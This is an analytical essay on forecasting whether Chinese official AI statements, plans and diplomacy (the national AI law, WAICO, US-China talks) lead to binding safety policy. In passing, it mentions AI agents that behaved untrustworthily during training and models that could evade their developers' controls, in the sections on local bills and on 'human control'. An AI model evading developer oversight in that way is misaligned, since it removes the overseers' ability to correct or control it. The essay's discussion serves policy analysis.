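These rates would have helped forecasters in 2023. Suppose one forecaster believed the newspapers and gave the AI law a 90% chance of reaching the legislature by May 2025. Another, who knew nothing about AI, checked which list the bill was on and used the 25% rate for low-priority projects. The first forecaster's Brier score would be 0.81 and the second's 0.06, where lower is better.

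Even a bill that succeeds can move slowly. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law took more than three years to get from the 2023 preparatory list, which also included the AI law, to the Standing Committee, although officials had already published a draft for comment. It moved to the submission list in 2025 but was not submitted that year. The People's Daily reported that it went to the Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, with rules for self-driving cars.

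### Why the law slowed

The best-documented reason for the delay is that officials and their advisers decided to regulate AI piece by piece. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who led one of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, explained the 2025 wording in two newspaper essays that AI Safety in China summarised. Zhang denied that the law had stalled. Legislators, Zhang wrote, would first add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, while regulators issued "small, fast, and targeted" rules, and comprehensive legislation would come later.

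Zhang's forecast was good. Five months later the legislature added its AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, the CAC published its companion-chatbot draft that December, and the traffic bill followed in 2026. But Zhang gave no deadlines, and the traffic part was closer to an announcement than a prediction, because the revision was already on the State Council's submission list when the 2025 plan came out.

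Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), defended the same approach in a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. Zhi argued that AI has so many uses that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles, whereas a rule for one sector can be precise. Lawmakers would meanwhile learn from court cases and local laws before writing a national one. Zhi thought the right time would depend on how well lawmakers understood AI's development, its uses in industry and the rules already in force. Because AI keeps changing, lawmakers could cite any of these conditions to justify waiting for years.

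Concern about burdening companies also appears in nearly everything officials and advisers say about the law. Zhi wanted it to give prominence to supporting innovation and to remove obstacles to AI's development. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese-language edition of Global Times, that AI legislation was a worldwide problem and needed to balance regulation and protection. This concern could plausibly have led someone to stop a draft, since the CAC tends to soften its AI rules after companies object, but these remarks don't show that it did.

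Rivalry between agencies is another plausible cause of the delay, though the evidence for it is weaker. A national law would have to settle some of the competition between agencies that Sheehan describes. Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that such a law should set out who decides which questions and by what procedure. That would take power from some agencies and give it to others. The State Council named no drafter for the AI law in 2023, but this is at most weak evidence of rivalry, because it named none for the other 33 bills on the preparatory list either. No official has publicly blamed the delay on a dispute between ministries.

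### What the scholars' drafts say about severe risks

Without an official text, scholars have written their own drafts. A team at CASS published its Model Law in August 2023 and released new versions in April 2024 and March 2025. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of the first version. Seven law schools published a rival draft, led by Zhang, in March 2024, and Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) called the timing of an actual law uncertain because of the legal complexity. Zhejiang University published another version in October 2026.

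Global Times wrote in 2024 that two or three drafts by scholars usually come before an important law. China had two such drafts for AI by the spring of 2024, but the national law was still delayed. Scholars' drafts are therefore a poor guide to when a law will pass, though they are more useful for seeing what lawmakers might consider.

The Model Law's strongest safety measure is a licence requirement for high-risk activities, which the government would put on a "negative list". Developers of anything else would only have to register. According to Akin Gump, the scholars separated the two to avoid overburdening companies. The licences could cover severe frontier risks if, for example, the government listed the training of models above some level of capability. How well the system protected against these risks would depend on what the government listed, and lobbying over the list would probably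 be intense.

According to AI Safety in China, Version 3.0 would also protect whistleblowers who report potential major harms or security risks. They could report a company for deliberately distorting the results of a safety assessment. Companies and central government departments would have to set up reporting channels, and retaliation would bring penalties. The clause could matter a great deal for frontier AI, where outsiders can rarely see what a developer's tests have found. But it would help expose faked tests for biological weapons risks only if developers had to run those tests.

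Provisions on severe risks can also disappear as a text becomes official. An early technical document behind China's generative AI safety standard mentioned deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. AI Safety in China found that the drafters removed this reference before the text became a draft national standard and did not restore it in the final version. The standard is only recommended, so a clause on the same risks in a binding law would presumably face at least as much resistance.

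Local AI legislation is another preview of a national law. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022. In 2026, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen gave AI bills a first reading, and Guangzhou's bill approached its third, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the Xinhua weekly 瞭望. Experts told the magazine that these bills were trial runs for a national law.

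All of these bills have "promotion" in their titles, but they also include safety assessments, ethics reviews and content labels. Several follow the earlier Shenzhen and Shanghai laws in requiring high-risk applications to be assessed before launch. Jiangsu's bill would let people affected by algorithmic decisions in fields such as medicine, finance and justice demand an explanation. The magazine links this right to keeping AI under human control and mentions recent disclosures that AI agents had behaved in untrustworthy ways during training. The right is worth having, but it would do very little about an agent that evades its developer's controls.

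The same experts wanted national law to settle who is liable when AI causes harm, and then who owns training data and AI-generated material. Zhi's own priorities include moving safety assessments and algorithm registration from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. That could give a later testing requirement a firmer legal basis, but it would not itself create the requirement.

### The statement of November 2026

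In March 2026 the head of the legislature promised more research on AI legislation, and three days later the justice minister promised to speed up that research, as Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reported. The State Council's May plan dropped the word "research" and called for faster legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the department for innovation and high technology at the NDRC, China's planning agency, said that the country would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法). Caixin reported the remarks and noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

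Most of Wang's statement repeats commitments from the May plan, in which the State Council had already promised comprehensive legislation, together with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The word "foundational" was a modest addition. The signal should therefore be dated 11 May 2026, when the plan came out, and a one-year deadline would run to May 2027.

Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering AI's whole life cycle. These could extend oversight to a model's training, well before the public can use it, but China's 2025 standard on generative AI already calls for providers to test for its 31 listed risks throughout a model's life cycle. A life-cycle standard would help with severe frontier risks only if it added them to the list.

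The setting is another reason for caution. The news conference was mainly about spreading AI through the economy, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Coverage of an earlier NDRC briefing also calls for caution. On 31 July the technology site IT之家 ran a headline saying that the NDRC would speed up the AI Law, but the article quoted the NDRC's spokesman only on the AI industry and on monitoring and preventing AI risks.

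The 2026 signal is better than the 2023 one in some ways. Officials from the legislature, the justice ministry and the NDRC have all spoken about AI legislation within a year. Lawmakers also have far more to draw on, including several years of experience with the CAC's rules and a growing set of local bills. Zhang had expected comprehensive legislation to follow this kind of groundwork.

The law has made no procedural progress, though. The State Council named an AI law in 2023, while officials in 2026 have promised "comprehensive legislation" without giving it a title. They have not named a drafting agency or published a text, and the legislature still has AI at the preparatory stage. Judging by earlier plans, these gaps matter more than the words "speed up". Xi was already using those words about AI laws in April 2025, just before the State Council removed the law from its list.

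No official has given a timetable for the AI law. The current legislature's term ends in March 2028, and readings usually take six to fourteen months, so the bill would have to reach the Standing Committee between about January and September 2027 to pass in this term. A bill on that schedule should appear by name among those listed for first review in the legislature's 2027 plan.

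## Whether statements to foreign audiences led to action

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the treaty establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The foreign minister had signed it only 113 days earlier. When the treaty was ratified, three days after a planning official promised faster AI legislation, the national AI law still had no published draft.

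Statements to foreign audiences need to be scored separately from Party documents because they can succeed as diplomacy without changing domestic policy. A speech at the United Nations may win partners or answer American criticism even if it never leads to any requirement for Chinese companies. Scoring the two together could make Party documents look like worse predictors of domestic policy than they are, or better ones if treaties count as successful predictions.

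### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, state media reported three broad goals and a "tentative" headquarters in Shanghai, but gave no timetable. Xi repeated the proposal that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea.

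On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. At least seven more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify.

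The signing came 355 days after the proposal, within a one-year deadline, and ratification came after 468 days. This is clearly a successful prediction at outcome level 1, but an easy one, because the government was announcing its own project and needed only some willing partners.

In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. An analyst who allowed one year for action would have recorded the statement as a false alarm. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was established 33 months after the initiative. It is outside the UN, although one of its functions is to promote "convergence" with the UN's work.

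The new body can do little about AI safety. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains the treaty article by article. One of the body's four purposes is to address AI risks collectively and promote safe and trustworthy AI. But its functions are mostly about development and coordination: matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training, open-source software, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. They don't include testing models or inspecting developers, and they cover only civilian AI, which leaves out autonomous weapons.

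The WAICO treaty creates a Council of member states and a Secretariat. The Council may add subsidiary bodies, and if it can't reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a further treaty. That seems optimistic for frontier AI, because the United States is not a member, so WAICO could not bind the American companies that lead the field. China does not need an international body to bind its own companies. A member that dislikes a decision can also leave on a year's notice.

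The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so the organization could start with only three members, two of which would form a quorum. More members will probably join. China has said that the early work will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South. An analyst would have been right to read Li's proposal as a plan for AI diplomacy rather than for an international safety inspector.

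### Talks with the United States

China can't carry out an agreement with Washington alone, so a failure here is weaker evidence of whether Chinese officials meant what they said. The US-China talks on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The official assessment is in the title of Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). But *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "being a trap".

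Geopolitechs describes a similar mismatch. The Americans wanted to know whether China would adopt comparable standards for controlling dangerous AI, while most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop the technology. Some also thought China was already ahead on regulation, because Chinese companies had to meet requirements on watermarks, training data and safety assessments while the United States had no federal AI law.

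Even so, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that November that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Formal talks then stopped. When Xi met President Trump in South Korea in autumn 2025, he said he saw "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. AI Safety in China noted that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI. The two governments agreed to restart the dialogue about six and a half months later, so Xi's remark counts as a correct prediction, though the restart also required Trump's agreement.

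| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans keep control of nuclear weapons | A shared principle without published procedures |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An intergovernmental AI dialogue | One session by 24 September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another session in November | Still described as planned on 24 November |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | No public details on 17 November of who would staff it |
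| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | Absent from Xinhua's report of the meeting |

The May summit produced an agreement to talk and little else on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the subjects that got only a "light touch". The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, which would have been by early July (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). On 24 September, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that a session had been held as part of the regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

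Two days later both governments announced that they had established an AI dialogue. They had agreed on this dialogue in May and had already held it once, but the incident channel was new. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

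The two sides also differed slightly on the date of the next session. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising it "by November" and the Chinese government "in November". Bessent then said he hoped to build the warning channel with China and exchange standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix Television's report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). But two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not explain what would happen after an alert.

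Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says only one thing about AI, which is that Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November, called for more communication to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a much more specific account that Bessent gave the next day, of an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The agreement may well exist, but a forecaster should wait for a Chinese text before treating it as a Chinese commitment.

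Experts on US–China relations surveyed for ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* had given only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. People involved in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every subject. So far the experts' lower expectations look more accurate, since the only substantive agreements concern nuclear weapons and, if Bessent is right, other military decisions.

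McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith without strong pressure from export controls. The slow progress fits this view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that neither government wanted to concede much. EconoTimes reports in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI. A Chinese refusal to accept limits would be much more informative if the United States had offered to accept the same ones.

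### From "human control" to a duty on developers

Two weeks after Xi announced the 2023 Initiative, which called for keeping AI under human control, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, agreeing to cooperate with the other signatories on the risks of frontier AI. The United States, the European Union and 25 other countries also signed, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). This was a new kind of signal from China because it had signed a text about frontier risks that it had not written alone.

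Neither text led to a binding Chinese rule on severe frontier risks, so both signals were false alarms at level 4. The Initiative's nearest result was the first AI Safety Governance Framework.

Chinese officials have kept repeating the phrase to foreign audiences. Li Qiang used it in Shanghai in July 2025. That September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that AI should stay under human control at all times. The AI clause that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law a month later contains no duty to keep AI under human control, though it would have been a convenient place for one.

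These repetitions shouldn't count as separate failures because they aren't separate signals. Xi's July 2026 call to forestall loss of control did add a new signal, but it is too soon to judge whether it led to action.

The phrase "human control" may also mean something different to diplomats than to AI researchers. In his Security Council speech, Ma warned about lethal autonomous weapons and terrorists who misuse AI. The agreement in Peru was about nuclear weapons, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen is about military operations. In all these cases, human control means that a person decides whether to use force. Governments can promise that without asking AI companies to do anything. Preventing a model from evading its developer's control is a different problem that would require imposing duties on the developer.

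Some of the language used with foreign audiences also appears in companies' voluntary commitments. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, the China AI Safety and Development Association hosted the release of revised company safety commitments. Signatories now promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in international discussions of AI safety. But the revised commitments did not define the frontier risks, and they dropped the earlier version's references to AI agents and robots. AI Safety in China found the accompanying descriptions of company practice too generic to reveal much about what any one company was doing.

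The same conference produced the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which contains 13 proposals for international cooperation. They included shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise, and a worldwide system for exchanging information about threats. No government body was responsible for carrying them out. The incident channel with the United States resembles the proposed information system, but it came 14 months later and involves only two countries. Bessent's interest in exchanging testing standards is similar to the proposal for shared testing platforms, but no agreement has followed.

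### What MIRI's memo can show

The best-known collection of these statements is MIRI's memo on promising signals from China, last updated on 13 October 2026. MIRI presents the memo's 13 entries as evidence that Chinese officials and prominent figures want to coordinate on AI.

Eight entries, including the Bletchley signature, come from officials or official bodies. All but TC260's third Framework were for foreign or international audiences, such as those at the Davos meeting, the UN Security Council and a summit with Biden. The entries do not include the 2024 plenum clause or the 2025 Politburo study session, although both carry more authority inside China than a speech at Davos.

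The other five entries are about scholars or the Association. Yi Zeng, a scientist who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, appears in four of them. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, so his views are a poor guide to the government's.

MIRI's list is good evidence against the claim that Chinese officials never talk about losing control of AI, because a single well-sourced quotation would refute it and the list has several. The list also includes the nuclear agreement, which is an actual diplomatic result.

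The thirteen encouraging quotations MIRI collected can't show how often such statements lead to action, because MIRI did not count the statements that led to no action or the discouraging ones. A government could make the same thirteen statements whether it always acted on them or never did.

The statements Chinese officials make most often are the least useful for predicting policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they endorse human control at 95% of international AI meetings in the year before a binding rule on frontier AI, and at 90% of meetings at other times. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so one more endorsement would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of such a rule within a year from 2% to about 2.1%.

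The official entries look more useful when sorted by what the speaker asked for. Li Qiang asked for a global governance framework, and WAICO followed. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang asked for discussions of robust rules under the UN, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026, though many other governments had also supported it. In 2023, Zhang Jun asked for a stop button and for testing throughout an AI system's life. More than three years later, China has only voluntary guidance on both for frontier models.

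### Beijing's refusal to slow down

In September 2026, prominent people in American technology and politics were calling for stricter control of AI. On 14 September, Rao reported that Beijing had dismissed American calls to slow AI development, while warning of AI's dangers itself. TC260 published its third Framework the same day. MIRI added the Framework to its memo in October but did not mention the dismissal.

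That omission illustrates the problem with the list. A reader of the memo would learn that Chinese technical officials worry about self-improving AI systems, but not that the government had rejected the most direct way to gain time to deal with them.

A government can want human control and still think that slowing down is unnecessary or would mainly help its rival. The refusal therefore lowers the chance of limits on how fast Chinese companies develop AI, or how capable their models become, more than it lowers the chance of compulsory safety tests.

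American behaviour gives Beijing some reason for suspicion. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Fudan University's AI governance centre noted a similar clash in May, when the American developer Anthropic warned in a report published during the Beijing summit that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to catch up. A Chinese official who already expects a trap would see an American proposal to slow down as another way of keeping China behind.

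Chinese experts who favour cooperation tend to want it limited. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and proposed narrow work in areas such as safety evaluation and incident reporting. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on testing methods and loss of control, but said China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". AI Safety in China collected both views around the May summit. These views are compatible with shared tests and warnings, which is roughly what the two governments have since discussed, but much less so with an agreed slowdown.

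### Why new bodies come more easily than limits

Statements to foreign audiences have led to new institutions much more often than to limits on developers. WAICO went from a proposal to a signed treaty in under a year, and China and the United States held their dialogue within about four months of agreeing to it. None of these statements has led to a binding duty on Chinese developers concerning severe frontier risks.

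Part of the explanation is probably that the ministries making the promises don't write the main rules for AI developers. The foreign ministry can negotiate and sign a treaty, and the commerce ministry can add AI to its trade talks, but the main rules come from the CAC. When a diplomat tells the Security Council that humans must control AI, the CAC doesn't have to turn that statement into a test that companies must pass.

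New bodies also benefit China and place little burden on its companies. WAICO gives China a headquarters in Shanghai and a forum for aligning technical standards, and its members mostly come from outside the Western alliances. According to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, some people in Washington see it as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. A limit on frontier models, however, would burden the companies that China hopes will catch up with American ones.

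The lack of an American partner also matters. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI. China could still regulate its own developers, as it does on content and labelling. But an offer to accept limits if the United States does too has had little chance of success, and as long as Chinese officials expect Washington to refuse, they can make it without expecting to have to carry it out.

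An agreement on what companies must do would be a better test. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposed that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If China accepted such a duty and the CAC then wrote it into a rule, it would be the first time a promise to foreigners had bound the companies that build frontier models.

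## How to turn a new official text into a forecast

The steps below are for someone who has just read a new speech on AI and wants to estimate how likely it is to lead to policy. Such a speech makes headlines the same day, but the plans, standards lists and drafts that show whether anything will follow take longer to find, and most are in Chinese.

1. Get the Chinese original. IT之家's headline of 31 July 2026 about a faster AI Law had no matching quotation, but 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, from a Hong Kong newspaper, attributes the promise directly to the planning agency's spokesman. Only a transcript can settle whether he named the law, which the State Council had not done in its plan two months earlier. Newsletters are a quick way to find originals. One is the fortnightly bulletin introduced in Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, whose editors monitor government filings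 and standards publications.

2. Compare the text with the last one of its kind, and compare the verbs within it. In March 2026 the legislature promised to "make" a law on cross-border corruption, to "advance the formulation" of one on Antarctic activities, and to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. By 6 November legislators had passed the first two, according to Xinhua. The AI law still had no published draft.

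3. Find out which agency has the job, and by when. The police ministry was responsible for revising the Road Traffic Safety Law and the water ministry for the Water Law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), a law firm's review of the plans. The AI law has never had a named drafter.

4. Look for a matching item in the legislative plans and standards lists, and check the State Council's plan against the legislature's. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) pointed out that the Trademark Law was missing from the State Council's plan, then added that the legislature had listed it. It was among the bills already under review, so the State Council had no further need to list it. If the item was on a list before the speech, the speech is an announcement.

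5. Set the base rate. Count how often items in the same position have led to the action within a period of the same length. It is best to do this before rereading the speech, because a striking phrase makes any low number look wrong.

6. Adjust it. Nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for Chinese AI texts, so 1.5 is a sensible default for new wording, close to what the currency-crisis indicators achieved on new data. A higher ratio needs a concrete reason, such as a newly named drafter or a public scandal. Scandals deserve attention because Chinese AI regulation is "highly reactive", in a description cited in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence*.

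7. Write down the probability, the deadline and the exact event, including what would not count.

8. Score the forecast on the deadline, and keep the failures in the record.

### The record so far

The table pools the main cases from the earlier sections, scored with a one-year deadline. Lead times run from the signal to the first public draft, except in the last row, where they run from draft to final rule.

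| Signal | Action expected | Level reached | Lead time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee outline, December 2020 | Rule on recommendation algorithms | 3 | 9 months | Hit |
| Same outline | Rule on deepfakes | 3 | 14 months | Late |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | Rule on generative AI | 3 | Draft came 17 days earlier | Not a prediction |
| State Council plan, June 2023 | AI law submitted | None | – | False alarm |
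| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Non-binding framework | 1 | 11 months | Hit |
| Same initiative | Binding rule on severe frontier risks | None | – | False alarm |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Binding rule on severe frontier risks | None | – | False alarm |
| State Council plan, 2024 | AI law submitted | None | – | False alarm |
| Plenum decision, July 2024 | New framework or body | 1 | 7 months (emergency plan) | Hit |
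| Same decision | Binding rule on severe frontier risks | None | – | False alarm |
| TC260 draft standards list, January 2025 | Standard on loss of control | None known | – | False alarm |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Guideline on AI emergencies | 2 | 5 months | Hit |
| Same session | Binding rule on severe frontier risks | None | – | False alarm |
| Li Qiang's speech, July 2025 | International AI body | 1 | 12 months | Hit |
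| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Rule on companion chatbots | 3 | 3 months | Hit |
| Government white paper, November 2025 | Binding rule on severe frontier risks | None | – | False alarm |
| Five CAC drafts, 2021–2025 | Final binding rules | 3 | 3 to 10 months | Five hits |

The white paper is the only new case. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI risks. The newsletter suggests that the drafters may simply have wanted to publicise China's part in a workshop on AI and chemical safety.

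Excluding the Politburo's 2023 sentence and the CAC drafts, six of the fifteen predictions were hits, one came true late and eight were false alarms. The hit rate depended heavily on the kind of measure the analyst expected. Four of the five predictions of a soft measure (levels 1 and 2) came true within a year, compared with two of the five predictions of a binding rule or law at level 3 and none of the five predictions at level 4.

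The fifteen cases are a small sample, drawn from eleven texts, and they are far from independent. Five of the eight false alarms concern the same missing rule on severe frontier risks, so a single decision in Beijing to leave these risks to voluntary guidance could explain all five. Two more concern the same missing AI law.

The two hits at level 3 are weaker evidence than they seem, because both came from starting with a finished rule and searching backward for an earlier text, as did the late arrival. Of the level 3 predictions, an analyst starting from the signal would have made only the two about the AI law, and both failed. The soft measures are also weak evidence, because they are so common that a forecaster could have predicted most of them without reading anything.

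It is not yet clear whether later policy will match several newer signals, including the State Council's plan of May 2026, Xi's July speech in Shanghai and Chen Yixin's September essay.

### Which texts come closest to action

Published drafts predict later AI safety policy far better than other official texts do. All five CAC drafts counted here became binding rules in under a year, although the count leaves out any drafts that the CAC abandoned.

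A place on a list of bills for submission or first review comes next. Nine of the 16 bills on the State Council's 2025 submission list had reached the legislature by the end of that year, and ADVANT Nctm counted only four as still pending in June 2026. Bills on the legislature's own list can move even faster. The plan that Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) announced on 11 May listed the law on cross-border corruption and the revised Water Law for first review, and both had passed by 6 November.

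Administrative regulations have an even better record. Of the 30 on the 2025 list, only seven carried over into 2026, and by June the State Council had approved five of those. The State Council made or revised 165 regulations between 2021 and 2025, compared with 60 bills it sent to the legislature, according to a justice ministry briefing reported by Huanqiu. Some regulations never appear in the plan, such as the 2025 change that created a visa for young foreign scientists, so a forecaster should never give an unlisted measure a zero probability.

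Standards work plans describe near-term action, but that action is usually only a recommended standard. TC260's record is mixed, since the loss-of-control standards it proposed in January 2025 were not among its priorities for 2026. Its newer report on AI agents will allow a better test in 2028, when forecasters can count how many of the proposed standards exist. The report proposed eight and gave six of them priority for the next one to two years, beginning with a basic security framework (AI Safety in China).

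Leaders' speeches and Party decisions are the furthest from action. Only one of them in the pooled table, the 2020 outline, was followed by a binding rule. A forecaster can still use them to choose which subjects to watch, then wait for the lists before predicting a date and for the draft before predicting what companies will have to do.

### Forecasting questions that already exist

Public forecasting sites have asked about AI in China for years, but they offer almost no record on Chinese safety policy. *AI in China*, a series on Metaculus, one of the largest sites, has 45 questions covering Chinese AI laboratories as well as policy. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked about capability. Forecasters gave it 83%, and the answer was yes. *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024) asked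 about American policy. Forecasters gave it 1%, and the answer was no. Both forecasts were good, but neither required interpreting a Party document, so they are little evidence of how well forecasters can predict Chinese safety policy from official texts.

The closest match is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025). It opened on 1 May 2025 and asked whether a binding national measure on AI would take effect by the end of the year. The question was careful to exclude drafts and to name a law firm's tracker as the source for resolving it. But regulators had already issued the labelling rule in March, with a start date of 1 September, so on a plain reading the answer was yes before anyone made a forecast. The site later suspended the question, so it has no useful score either.

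Mantic's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?* reproduces a more ambitious question from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, on whether Party leaders will come to take artificial general intelligence seriously by the end of 2026. The question resolves yes if at least three of five criteria are met. One is an official document that treats the most advanced general-purpose AI as a separate category of risk and proposes specific tools for it, such as licences or computing thresholds. The market stood at 40%, with very little trading. The criteria are unusually detailed, but leaders could satisfy some of them with speeches alone, so a yes would not necessarily mean that policy had changed.

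A second market concerns a joint American and Chinese benchmark for AI safety by the end of 2027. The question requires a jointly published document. Mantic's forecast, published in spring 2026, distinguishes this from a readout with vague safety language, which would be much more likely. Someone who reads only the question's title can easily forecast the wrong event.

### A draft AI law by the end of 2027

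The first forecast is that a draft AI law will reach the Standing Committee by 31 December 2027. It comes true if the published agenda of a session held by then includes a government or committee bill mainly about AI, whatever its title. Amendments to other laws don't count, nor do scholars' drafts or texts that a ministry has published only for comment.

The committee held six sessions in 2025, according to *Year in Review* by Changhao, the editor of NPC Observer. At that pace, there will be about seven more chances to submit the bill.

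The best available base rate comes from the State Council's 2023 preparatory list, which included the AI law. At most nine of its 34 bills reached the legislature within two years. If the chance is the same every month, that is about 15% over the 13 months from early December 2026. Two other records give lower figures. About a quarter of the low-priority bills in the legislature's five-year plans were reviewed within five years, which is about 6% over 13 months. None of the 25 bills on the State Council's 2025 preparatory list had come under review by the time of the 2026 plan, which gives about 4% by Laplace's rule.

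Recent statements are a reason to choose a higher probability. The State Council moved from studying AI legislation to promising faster legislation, and the planning agency repeated the promise in November. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University also published a draft "basic law" of only 13 pages, less than half the length of the two earlier scholars' drafts. It would leave the details to later regulations, and a ministry could prepare a text of that kind much faster than a full code.

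Other evidence suggests that a unified AI law is not close. AI Safety in China noted that two state media articles from that same month argued that "conditions are not ripe" for one. Delegates to the legislature have repeatedly proposed an AI law, but the committees that handle such proposals gave no meaningful news of one in their latest reports, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. In the Legal Daily interview where he defended regulating AI piece by piece, the researcher Zhi Zhenfeng set out priorities for the next three to five years, which suggests no great hurry. ADVANT Nctm also observes that the bills that slipped from 2025 into 2026 generally involved complicated policy questions, and an AI law would too.

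A long delay would not be unusual. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* notes that scholars finished a draft law on personal information in 2005 at a government office's request. The legislature did not pass such a law until 2021.

| Base rate | Where it comes from | No adjustment | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | State Council's 2025 preparatory list | 4% | 6% | 11% |
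| 6% | Low-priority bills in five-year plans | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| 15% | State Council's 2023 preparatory list | 15% | 21% | 35% |

A reasonable forecast is 20%. It uses the default ratio for new wording and, because several agencies are now asking for the law, the highest of the three base rates. A forecaster who distrusts the statements could defend 5%. A forecast above 35% would need evidence that someone is writing the bill.

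The next useful update will come when the 2027 plans are published, probably in May. If the State Council puts an AI law on its submission list, the base rate rises to 56%, the share of bills on the 2025 list that were submitted within the year. If it doesn't, the forecast should drop to perhaps 3%, which leaves room for an unlisted bill. The legislature's 2026 plan allows bills outside the list when the Party leadership needs them, including for national security and new technology industries (全国人大常委会).

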